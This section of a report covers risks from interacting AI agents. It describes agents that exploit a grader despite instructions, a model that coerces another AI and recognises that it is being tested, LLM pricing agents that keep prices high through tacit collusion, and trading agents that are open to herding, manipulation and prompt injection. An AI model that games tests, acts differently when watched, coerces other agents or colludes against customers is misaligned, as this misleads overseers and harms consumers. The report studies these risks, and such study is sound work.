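Other features of the incident are more ordinary. The remaining 5% or so of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, though here without its usual safeguards. The notes in May began with a missing data file, which any office agent might encounter. Companies often give their agents shared files on purpose, as in the coding pipelines described earlier. Wijk and colleagues note that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, so stricter isolation at OpenAI would not remove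 the problem elsewhere.

A Google DeepMind experiment was closer to a normal workplace in one respect, because the researchers told the agents to collaborate. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes 100 agents working on 71 problems with a bulletin board, direct messages and a shared library. The researchers warned them in the instructions that any attempt to get round the grader would earn no credit. In the first hour the agents properly solved 37 problems. Then one agent got stuck and ran into a fault in the grader. The system copied every accepted answer into the library, so all the agents could have studied a successful cheat. The 14% figure suggests that a rule in the instructions restrains most agents but isn't enough on its own, particularly where a few can do serious damage.

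Agents may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management*, a study of six models, found signs that a DeepSeek model, whose full chain of thought was visible, recognised the test in 10 of 30 conversations. Its coercion of the other AI tended to go further in those conversations, so recognising the test may have encouraged it. When the researchers described the model as a coordinator among peers instead of a manager, recognition fell to 4 of 30 conversations but coercion stayed near its maximum, so at least this model did not need to recognise the test to coerce the other AI.

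In July, the agents wrote constantly about the scorer, and much of what they did makes sense only as an attempt to pass a test. A company's booking agent has no such test to pass, but it may still have a target to meet, a step that keeps failing and a shared folder where another agent has left a workaround.

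## Can pricing agents keep prices high without an agreement?

Pricing agents at rival firms can coordinate just by watching each other's prices, without the notes that OpenAI's agents left one another. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices high by reacting to each other's behaviour, with no agreement or direct communication. Human managers can collude this way too, but software checks prices more often and reacts faster, and the firms using it may not know that collusion is happening.

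### Why a price cut might not pay

Suppose two hotels on the same street in Lisbon let agents set their room prices each week. Each hotel earns €10,000 a week if both charge a high price and €4,000 if both cut prices to compete. If only one cuts its price, it takes most of the guests and earns €18,000 that week. If the hotels faced this choice only once, each would have good reason to cut, and both would end up with €4,000. Economists call a price supracompetitive if it is above the level that this one-shot competition produces.

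The calculation changes when the hotels meet every week. Suppose each agent charges the high price until the other cuts, and then competes for good. A cut now gains €8,000 this week but loses €6,000 in every later week. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of €1 earned next week. In thousands of euros, keeping the price high is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). Cutting is worth 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is at least as good when:

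δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

δ ≥ (18 − 10) / (18 − 4) ≈ 0.57

A hotel would therefore cut its price only if it valued €1 next week at less than 57 cents today. Few businesses are that impatient unless they expect to close. It is harder for the hotels to settle on the same high price without discussing it, notice each other's cuts, and expect retaliation. If a cut goes unnoticed for a second week, the hotel that made it earns €18,000 in both weeks, and the threshold rises to about 76 cents (√0.57). Software that checks rivals' prices every hour makes collusion easier because hotels notice cuts sooner.

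The theory shows only that high prices can last. Constant competition between two hotels is also stable, since neither gains by raising its price alone. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, point out that theory cannot predict which outcome a particular pricing program will reach, so researchers have to run the program to find out.

They often report the results with a profit-gain index, which is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the profit each firm would earn if a single owner set all the prices:

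(observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If €10,000 is the most each hotel could earn under one owner, an observed profit of €7,000 scores (7 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 0.5. Lee notes a weakness in this measure in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). The score falls below zero when prices are too low, but also when they are so high that customers stay away. A market can score zero while its remaining customers pay more than a monopolist would charge, so researchers need to report prices as well.

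### Learning algorithms and German petrol stations

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that most later work builds on. The sellers in that experiment used Q-learning, a method that predates language models. A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price in each situation, such as after a rival cuts its price. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random. It then updates the estimate for the price it chose, based on the result.

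The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate, yet they learned to charge prices above the competitive level. According to Lee, they also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. This second finding matters more because it matches the theory of how rivals sustain collusion.

It was less clear that a real firm could use such a program, since training is long and costly and competitors can exploit the program. In the tests by Bichler and colleagues, learning programs that saw only their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle. A shop that changed its price every hour would need more than 11 years to complete 100,000 rounds, although it could do some of the training in a simulation.

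The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied areas with two competing stations. According to Lee, they found that profit margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, a station that adopted it alone should have benefited too. The pattern therefore suggests that interaction between the programs raised margins. It can't show, however, whether the programs punished price cuts. Stations also choose when to adopt software, so adopters may have differed from the rest in other ways.

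### What happened with language models

The main practical obstacle to pricing with Q-learning is the training it requires, whereas a language model can set prices without separate training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models collude too. They put two GPT-4 agents in a market closely modelled on the one Calvano and colleagues had used. They chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of the five models they tried that found the most profitable price when it had no competitor.

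Each run lasted 300 rounds. After every round, an agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit. It could also write down plans and insights for its next turn, because the model kept no memory between turns. The researchers did not give the agents the demand formula, tell them that their rival was a program, or mention retaliation.

Both versions of the instructions told the agent to put long-run profit first and differed only in what followed. One, here called the profit prompt, added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The other, the undercutting prompt, encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

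Each unit cost 1 to produce. The competitive price was 1.47, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would have charged, was 1.92. Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times and measured prices over the last 50 rounds. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The profit prompt led to significantly higher prices, some above 1.92, and to profits close to the monopoly level. Prices also stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random and when one firm had a better product.

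In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with the profit prompt and GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, which still did not price competitively. The average price was 1.79. Average profit was 27.2, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under a monopoly, so the profit-gain index was about 0.43. The median run scored higher, at 0.60, because some low-profit runs pulled the average down.

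Agents that buy can also keep prices low without an agreement. Fish and colleagues tested two agents in repeated auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. The agents often bid well below the item's value if their instructions mentioned that lower bids bring higher profits, but they bid close to the full value if the instructions mentioned that higher bids win more often. Other researchers have reported collusive profits among programs that trade securities.

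A shopkeeper could easily miss this behaviour. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether using it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not. That may have been accurate for explicit requests to fix prices, but it did not predict how two copies of the model behaved in a market. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, though nobody has shown that these tools collude.

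### Which differences between agents break collusion

Two copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to choose the same high price and respond to price cuts in the same way. Real competitors may use different models, data and instructions, which could make it harder for them to settle on a shared price. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 find that some of these differences have a large effect and others have almost none.

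Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. They varied the agents' patience by instructing them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods. Two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price, while two that considered only immediate profit charged almost exactly that price. A patient agent paired with an impatient one raised prices by only 10%. Giving one agent less access to its rival's past prices cut the rise to 7%. Both results fit the hotel example, where an impatient rival has more reason to cut its price and a rival can't punish a cut it doesn't see.

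Vague instructions about patience may not be enough to lower prices. When Fish and colleagues changed the undercutting prompt to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. Keppo and colleagues gave their agents a specific horizon, which may be easier for a model to apply, but the two studies also used different models.

The evidence is mixed on whether having more sellers makes it harder to keep prices high. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. The competitive price usually falls as sellers join, so the 36% may partly reflect a lower baseline. However, Lee found strong collusion among four sellers using certain models.

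Lee tested the cheapest Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models with their reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. In each run, four firms competed for 200 rounds. Either all four used the same model, two firms used each of two models, or each firm used a different model. Lee ran each combination 20 times. When all four firms used the same model, they captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly with Claude, 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. With GPT they captured none, but customers did not benefit, because prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled.

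Mixing models did not significantly reduce collusion on average. Markets that mixed Gemini with other models were more collusive than the same models' single-model markets, because Gemini opened with the highest price and stayed high. Adding Claude had the opposite effect because it opened lower and followed its rivals' price cuts. The market with all four models was less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT firms were enough to stop any market from settling.

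In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues studied firms that choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. In markets without controls, half the runs ended in severe collusion, with firms dividing the products between them. According to Lee, pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

How a firm connects a model to its pricing system can matter more than which model it buys. Bichler and colleagues studied a market in which two firms sell identical products and the cheapest seller wins every customer, which should push prices almost down to cost. Agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of both firms' prices and set a new price every round. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents received only a summary of past results and, every 25 rounds, chose a range of prices and a probability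 for each. The second setup is also cheaper because the firm calls the model less often, so cost might lead some firms to the less collusive setup.

| How the agents differ | Study | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One is patient and one is not | Keppo and colleagues | Price rise fell from 22% to 10% |
| One sees less of its rival's past prices | Keppo and colleagues | Price rise fell from 22% to 7% |
| One is a language model and one a Q-learning program | Keppo and colleagues | Rise of 2% if the program had stopped learning, 8% if it had not |
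| One runs a larger version of the model | Keppo and colleagues | Rise of 21%, almost unchanged |
| They run models from different providers | Lee | No significant change on average, but large differences between combinations |
| One posts single prices and one chooses among prices by probability | Bichler and colleagues | Prices can stay above cost, with one firm undercutting the other |

Encouraging firms to buy from different AI providers might therefore do little to prevent collusion. Differences in patience, information or type of algorithm weakened collusion more reliably than differences in provider. When Keppo and colleagues paired a large model with a small one, the difference in size gave them separate roles, with the large model setting the high price and the small one following.

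When one pricing agent keeps the price high and another follows at a slightly lower price, the follower tends to earn more. In Lee's mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini kept the price high while its partners charged a few cents less and took more of the customers. Fish and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave one agent the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt. The agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. A firm that compared pricing tools by profit might therefore switch to one that follows. If every firm did so, no agent would be left to keep the price high, although no study has yet tested what happens when firms can change tools partway through.

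### Strategy, poor learning or the wording of a prompt?

Prices can stay high without tacit collusion, because a program that has explored too little may never discover that a lower price would earn more. Lee cites two studies that explain some results with Q-learning this way. Bichler and colleagues found a clear case among the simpler programs, in which two copies of UCB, a standard learning method, kept prices close to the maximum allowed. In these tests, each copy learned only from its own profits, not from the other's price, so neither could have been punishing the other for a price cut.

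Poor learning doesn't explain all the results with language models. Before testing for collusion, Keppo and colleagues checked that their agents could find both the monopoly price and the competitive price to within 5%. The same model then set competitive prices when its instructions made it impatient and much higher prices when they made it patient. If the agents were unable to find a better price, there would be no reason for patience to raise their prices.

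Fish and colleagues looked for a cause in the agents' written plans. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's written reasons can be a poor guide to why it acted, so the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the next price by an average of 0.039, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both changes are small compared with the monopoly markup of about 0.92, but they show that the plans affected prices.

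The evidence that agents carried out the punishment is weaker. Fish and colleagues used ordinary price movements to estimate how each agent responded to its rival's previous price. With the profit prompt, when the rival's price was 0.10 lower, the agent's price in the next round was about 0.01 lower. Agents also tended to stay near their own last price, so if one agent cut its price by 0.10 and kept it there, its rival's price would eventually fall by about 0.02.

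A response that small would not deter a firm that knew about it from cutting its price. Suppose both firms charge the monopoly price and each earns about 34 a round. By the experiment's demand formula, a firm that permanently cut its price to 1.70 would still earn about 39 after its rival's full response. An agent might respond more strongly to a sudden large cut than this average suggests. Even so, the agents may have kept prices high because they expected a price war that their rival would never have started. Lee's results also suggest this, since Gemini cut its price after only about one in five new undercuts once a market had settled.

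Some of the high prices were also mistakes, since two colluding firms gain nothing by charging more than a monopolist would. Prices exceeded the monopoly level in some of Fish and colleagues' runs and normally did so in Lee's GPT markets.

The prompt's wording also matters, and in one case it determined whether prices generally ended above the competitive level. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profit prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, though only about 5% went above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average fell below the competitive price and only 29% of runs ended above it. The original finding that both prompts lead to high prices therefore does not hold for every model.

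Training can also change the prices that agents set. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with two versions trained further on simple economic games. One learned to maximise its own payoff, and the other also learned to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Under a prompt that implicitly favoured collusion, all three priced above the competitive level, with ordinary GPT-4o charging the most and the second trained version the least. Under a prompt that emphasised competition, GPT-4o still priced slightly above the competitive level, while the version trained for its own payoff charged the competitive price. The paper also found that GPT-4o cooperates too readily in other games and responds too little to incentives. Some of its high pricing may therefore come from a general tendency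 to cooperate rather than a calculation about future profits.

Agents whose prices depend on the wording of their prompts may still be acting strategically, because an instruction can change the strategy an agent follows. But this sensitivity to wording makes it hard to predict how much collusion to expect in practice. Businesses write their own prompts, and a shopkeeper might naturally tell an agent to protect profitability. Together, the experiments show fairly convincingly that language models can keep prices high without communicating, but they give weaker evidence on whether the threat of punishment keeps prices high. Customers pay the same whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on it, because better models might make fewer pricing mistakes and still be able to collude.

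### What changes when sellers can talk

Direct messages should make collusion easier, because sellers can agree on a price instead of guessing which one their rivals have in mind. Sellers can also explain a price cut before anyone retaliates. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested this in a simulated metals market where buyers and sellers both name prices. Five sellers valued each lot at $80 and five buyers valued it at $100. In each of 30 rounds, the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint. All the agents ran GPT-4.1. Sellers could message one another in ten sessions but not in another ten.

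The instructions did not suggest using the messages to collude. Sellers who could send messages still asked for higher prices, and their asking prices moved closer together over the session. A second model, which read the sellers' private reasoning but not their messages, also found more signs of coordination.

The effect on actual trades is much less certain. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages (95% confidence interval $88.06 to $92.87) and $87.71 without ($86.18 to $89.69), but the intervals overlap. Average total profit was lower with messages, at $451 compared with $613, but those intervals also overlap. Dividing profit by the average margin gives a rough estimate of 43 lots sold per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. The sellers seem to have agreed on prices that many buyers refused to pay. That would still be harmful, because every unsold lot was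 worth $20 more to a buyer than to its seller.

Agrawal and colleagues take $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the two valuations. However, with equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, any price from $80 to $100 would clear the market. A price of $92 therefore favors the sellers but does not necessarily show that they colluded.

Pressure from management had a clearer effect on prices than messages did. In another set of sessions, the sellers' instructions included a note from the chief executive threatening to decommission them if their margins were too low. The average trade price rose to $96.26, well outside the range for sellers that had messages but no such threat, but profit did not rise. An owner who demands high margins from an agent may therefore get high prices and fewer sales.

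Messages between sellers may still be harmful despite these results. The sessions were short, and sellers with messages profited more from their higher asking prices towards the end. Fish and colleagues mention a more recent test by Andon Labs, which evaluates AI agents, where models used other means of communication to collude. Messages also leave a record, and competition law generally targets agreements, so firms whose agents exchange messages may face more legal risk than those whose agents only watch prices.

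### When the platform and the sellers exploit the buyer's agent

So far the colluding agents have all been rival sellers, or rival bidders in an auction. A platform and its sellers may also make separate choices that both work against a shopping agent. Suppose the traveller's assistant searches a booking site for a hotel in Lisbon. The site ranks the results, and the hotels write their own descriptions. If the assistant tends to pick the first result, the site can sell the top position, and a hotel can gain by buying it and writing a description that makes the model more likely to choose that hotel.

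*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) calls this vertical tacit collusion because the platform and the sellers are at different levels of the market. Unlike the hotels in the example at the start of this section, neither side has to resist a tempting price cut or punish the other, because each gains from exploiting the assistant whatever the other does. "Collusion" is therefore a loose description, and it may be more accurate to describe two independent forms of exploitation that make each other worse.

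Shopping agents probably have weaknesses of this kind. In a test that Affonso cites, Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of a list 77% of the time. Another test found that agents strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, so being fast gave sellers an advantage 10 to 30 times larger than being better did. People have similar biases, but these vary from person to person. Millions of shoppers who use the same model may all be exposed to the same bias, so a trick that works once is likely to keep working.

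To estimate the harm, Affonso simulated a platform, six sellers of different quality and a shopping agent. The platform and sellers used Q-learning, and each of the 100 trials lasted 20,000 rounds. Affonso measured harm by consumer surplus, defined here as the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

| Who learns to exploit the shopping agent | Consumer surplus | Change from a fair market |
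|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | 9.6% higher |
| Platform only | 0.222 | 27.0% lower |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | 37.1% lower |

The two separate effects add up to a loss of 17.4%, less than half the loss when both sides learned. Sellers' tactics helped consumers when the platform ranked products by quality, because better sellers earned higher margins and could afford to promote themselves more. When the platform ranked products only by what sellers paid, low-quality sellers could buy the top places and use the same tactics to turn those places into sales.

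This gives the platform most of the control. In another test, Affonso fixed how much weight the ranking gave to payments. Sellers' tactics still helped consumers at a weight of 67% but caused severe harm at 100%. Affonso concludes that the harm begins only when a platform's ranking ignores quality altogether. But the test included no weights between 67% and 100%, so it can't show whether a ranking based 80% or 90% on payment would be safe.

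The shopping agent in the simulation was a fixed formula, not a language model. It added points for a high position, a badge or a persuasive description, with the size of each bias taken from earlier studies. It could not learn from bad purchases, and its developer could not correct it. Real developers have some incentive to correct their agents, at least if customers notice that their agent keeps choosing poor hotels. The percentages therefore describe what could happen if the biases stay as they are and both sides learn to use them. Nobody has yet measured the same effect with a live shopping agent on a real platform.

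## Can trading agents destabilise or manipulate financial markets?

Trading programs can do damage quickly because they send orders in fractions of a second and every trade changes the price that other programs see. Collusion between hotels' pricing agents does damage much more slowly, by overcharging guests a little at a time. The best-known failures of trading programs happened years before anyone connected a language model to a market.

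### Two failures of automated trading

On 6 May 2010, a US fund manager set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The fund manager's program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The two main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed what happened next in a joint report that September.

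The fund manager's selling program started at 2:32 pm. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very rapidly and avoid holding much for long, were among the first buyers. At 2:41 pm they began to sell, often to one another, so the same contracts changed hands repeatedly. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Because the fund manager's program tied its pace to trading volume, this activity made it sell faster, even though few new buyers had arrived.

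The E-mini fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 pm the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover. By then the fall had spread to individual shares. Many automated firms had stopped trading, and some shares could be sold only at token prices. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from their level moments earlier, some at a cent a share or less. The exchanges cancelled these trades, and most prices were close to normal by 3 pm.

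None of these programs had to malfunction for this to happen. Manipulation may have played some part, since the London trader Navinder Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. How much his orders contributed that afternoon is still disputed.

The failure at Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, on 1 August 2012 began when a technician installing new code missed one of eight servers. The new code reused a setting that still switched on an old function on that server. The old function kept sending orders because it no longer received the signal that a customer's order was complete. In 45 minutes Knight sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, and it lost over $460 million. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, staff made matters worse by removing the new code from the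 seven servers where it worked, which set off the old function there too.

US regulators added or tightened several safeguards after these events.

| Safeguard | What it does |
|---|---|
| Limits on single shares (pauses from 2010, price bands from 2013) | Stop a share from trading far outside its recent price range |
| Market-wide circuit breakers (revised in 2013) | Pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again at 13%, and close the market for the day at 20% |
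| Market access rule (adopted in 2010) | Makes brokers check orders against preset limits before they reach an exchange |
| Rules on market systems (adopted in 2014) | Make exchanges and other core systems test their technology and report failures |

The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking the market access rule, which was already in force when the firm failed. Such a rule can stop one firm from sending millions of unintended orders, but it does little to prevent many firms from all selling at once while each stays within its limits.

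### How correlated orders add up

Herding means many traders taking the same action at the same time, which amplifies price moves. Many small traders selling together can push prices down as much as one enormous seller.

Suppose 100 traders each send one order a minute. Purchases count as positive and sales as negative, and each trader's order averages zero with a standard deviation of one unit. If *n* is the number of traders, σ² the variance of each order and ρ the correlation between any two traders, the variance of their total is:

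nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

If the traders act independently, ρ is zero and the variance is 100. The standard deviation of the total is then only 10 units, because most purchases and sales cancel out. If ρ is 0.3, the variance is 100 + (100 × 99 × 0.3) = 3,070, and the standard deviation is about 55 units. The typical imbalance between buying and selling is more than five times as large, even though no trader has become more active.

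The difference is much greater for extreme outcomes. Suppose the market can absorb net sales of 30 units a minute before the price drops sharply, and that net sales per minute follow a bell curve. Independent traders would exceed that limit about once in 740 minutes, compared with about 29% of minutes for traders with a correlation of 0.3.

More traders normally make a market steadier, but correlation removes most of this benefit. When ρ is 0.3, the totals for the 100 traders spread as widely as those for about three independent traders, each 31 times as large. Even a correlation of 0.01, which is too weak for any firm to notice in its own records, raises the spread from 10 units to 14.

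The calculation also leaves out any further sales that the first fall prompts. If a 1% fall prompts sales that lower the price by another 0.5%, and each later round of sales lowers it by half as much as the round before, the total fall is 1% ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2%. If each round instead lowers the price by nine-tenths as much as the one before, the total is 10%.

Correlated selling isn't always harmful. If a company has lost its main customer, its shares should fall, and they reach the right price sooner when traders all read the news correctly. Correlated selling is dangerous when traders share a mistake, or when a falling price forces them to sell regardless of what the asset is worth.

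### Would AI agents trade alike?

Two agents with different owners could sell at the same moment without observing each other. If both run the same model, read the same news service and have similar instructions about risk, they may make the same decision. Their prompts may also have come from the same supplier's template.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on how markets operate, explains that a market can set sensible prices even if individual traders are naive, because their errors tend to cancel out if they are independent. Agents that share a model or training data may make the same errors. A market that works well with random traders may therefore work badly with agents that are individually much cleverer.

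Language models may be less prone to herding than people. In 2025 two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, repeated classic laboratory studies of herding, using language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own private information than people had, and less on what other traders were doing. They could still be led to follow the crowd when instructed to maximise profit. In experiments like these each trader receives a private clue, but agents in a real market may all receive the same headline, so they could all sell at once even if they ignore one another.

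Figures on suppliers give a rough idea of how much financial firms might have in common. A survey published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in October 2026, and summarised in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), found that outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those that firms rated highly material. This shows that firms depend on outside suppliers, but not that they use the same ones or that their systems trade alike. Choosing different suppliers would not necessarily help. In Lee's pricing experiments, described in the previous section, mixing models from several providers did not reliably reduce collusion.

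Investors also crowd into the same trades without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes hedge funds that borrow heavily and follow similar strategies in several countries' government bond markets. The Bank's market contacts said that sales by such funds contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs. Agents would therefore add to a correlation that already exists, and the 0.3 used above is only an assumption about the total. To measure how much agents add, researchers would have to give agents of different designs the same news and compare their orders.

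### Speculators that learn to hold back

Herding agents trade too much in one direction. Agents with information about an asset's value can profit by trading too little, much as colluding hotels do by filling fewer rooms at a higher price.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied this with a simulated market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). The speculators in it are programs that learn by trial and error, using the same Q-learning method as the early pricing experiments. In each round, several speculators find out what an asset is worth and choose how much to buy or sell, while other people trade for reasons unrelated to its value. A dealer called the market maker sets the price based on the total of all orders, without knowing which came from the speculators.

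As a simplified example, suppose two of the speculators know that a share is worth €10 more than its current price. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by €1, and both pay the final price. If they compete, each buys about 3,300 shares, the price rises by €6.67 and each earns about €11,100. If each buys only 2,500, the price rises by €5 and each earns €12,500. But one of them could then earn about €14,100 at the other's expense by buying 3,750, so both will keep to 2,500 only if something discourages this.

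Dou and colleagues found two ways in which the programs came to hold back without agreement, communication or intent to collude. One is the threat of punishment familiar from tacit collusion. A speculator cannot see a rival's orders, but it can see the price. If the price moves further than it should have, the speculator can trade heavily for a while, which cuts everyone's profit. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* reports that this arises only when price efficiency and information asymmetry are not too high. This makes sense because the threat works only if prices reveal enough about a rival's orders and there is enough extra profit to protect.

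The programs can also trade cautiously because they all make the same learning error, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". If unrelated trades happen to move the price against a program's large order, the program lowers its estimate of what large orders earn and stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. When a large order does well by luck, the program repeats it, and later results correct the estimate. The errors that remain therefore tend to make the programs more cautious. Since all the speculators learn in the same way, they become cautious together, even in efficient markets.

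In both cases the speculators under-react to what they know. In the example, the price would reflect half of their information instead of two-thirds. This makes the price less accurate for investors who rely on it, and Dou and colleagues find that liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, also falls. The cause still matters for prevention, because programs that explored more thoroughly might stop making the shared error but might also get better at punishing rivals.

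*Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites work by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers, trained by a more advanced form of trial and error, settled on spreads above the competitive level. The spread is the gap between a market maker's buying and selling prices, so every investor who trades through the market maker pays it.

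These are all simulations of learning programs, not language models. The programs practised against one another in markets with fixed rules, whereas a real market changes while a program is learning. The results are good evidence that collusion doesn't require an explicit agreement in this kind of market either, but they don't show that any trading firm's software colludes.

### Leading trend-followers into a bad trade

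*How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, October 2026), an article on newer research featuring Dou and Goldstein, describes how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, which are people or programs that buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. Economists have known since at least 1990 that well-informed traders may prefer feeding a price trend to correcting it.

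In an invented example of the trade, a share is worth €100, and every 1,000 shares bought or sold moves the price by €1.

| Step | Price | Average paid or received |
|---|---|---|
| Speculators buy 5,000 shares | Rises from €100 to €105 | €102.50 |
| Trend-followers see the rise and buy 8,000 | Rises to €113 | €109.00 |
| Speculators sell their 5,000 | Falls to €108 | €110.50 |
| Trend-followers see the fall and sell their 8,000 | Falls to €100 | €104.00 |

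The speculators make €8 a share, or €40,000 in total, and the trend-followers lose the same amount. If the trend-followers had not reacted, the speculators would have bought and sold at the same average price and made nothing. The share price rises by €13 and then falls back to where it began, without any news.

Planning matters here because the first purchase, considered alone, means overpaying for a €100 share. To find a reason to buy, a program must look more than one step ahead and predict how the trend-followers will respond.

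Coordination matters because each speculator wants to sell first. If two speculators hold 2,500 shares each, the first to sell gets an average of €111.75 and the other €109.25. A third speculator might also spoil the plan by selling at €105, before the trend takes hold. The scheme is therefore more fragile than holding back, and it needs trend-followers who don't learn from their losses. Some trend-followers could be AI agents, and if they share a model, they may respond to a price rise in the same predictable way, which would make the scheme easier to plan.

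### False information aimed at agents

A manipulator could try to mislead other people's trading programs without running one. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost about 1%, or roughly $136 billion, before recovering within minutes. Programs that scanned headlines for alarming words probably contributed to the fall, though human traders saw the message too.

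A language model could do better than those programs, because it can detect that no other news organisation has confirmed a report or that the wording is odd. But unlike a keyword scanner, it is open to prompt injection. An attacker who plants a false story has to persuade traders that something has happened, whereas one who injects an instruction could tell an agent to sell without giving a reason. Unit 42's unordered share purchase was a small example of this.

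Shared models would also make planted information more effective. An attacker who knew which model many funds used could buy access to it, test different versions of a story in private and publish the one that worked best. Each fund might see only one poor decision by its own agent, while the market received hundreds of similar orders at once. In the earlier calculation, this would amount to raising ρ at a moment the attacker chose.

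To profit, the attacker would still usually need to take a position beforehand, which leaves a record for investigators, and the false report would have to be believed long enough for the attacker to sell. A small company's shares would probably be an easier target than a national index, because fewer orders are needed to move the price and fewer people are checking the news.

### How the Bank of England's view has changed

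The Bank of England has discussed trading agents in unusual detail, and its concern has grown over the past year. Its Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, then an outside member of the committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point. Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, reports that Hall named herding as a possible future risk.

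Parliament's Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank cited its scenario analysis and simulations, including tests of whether herding could amplify a sell-off.

In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned a central banking forum in Portugal in June 2026 that agents that respond alike to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if they drift from their original goals. She argued that regulators now need to know whether the system can observe and contain what the models do together, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

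The simulations Breeden described are called Project Logos. The Bank is working on them with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. Language-model agents trade as portfolio managers in an artificial market, and the researchers look for features of the agents' design that lead to herding. The project may also test remedies, such as adding a public goal like market stability to the agents' objectives. Breeden presented it as an experiment in progress and reported no results.

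Hall discussed the subject again in November 2026, when he was about to leave the committee. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall thought agents might collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity. However, he did not ask for new regulation. According to Legal 500, he argued that people have always had to worry about whether those they delegate to share their aims, and he emphasised governance, transparency and compliance with existing rules.

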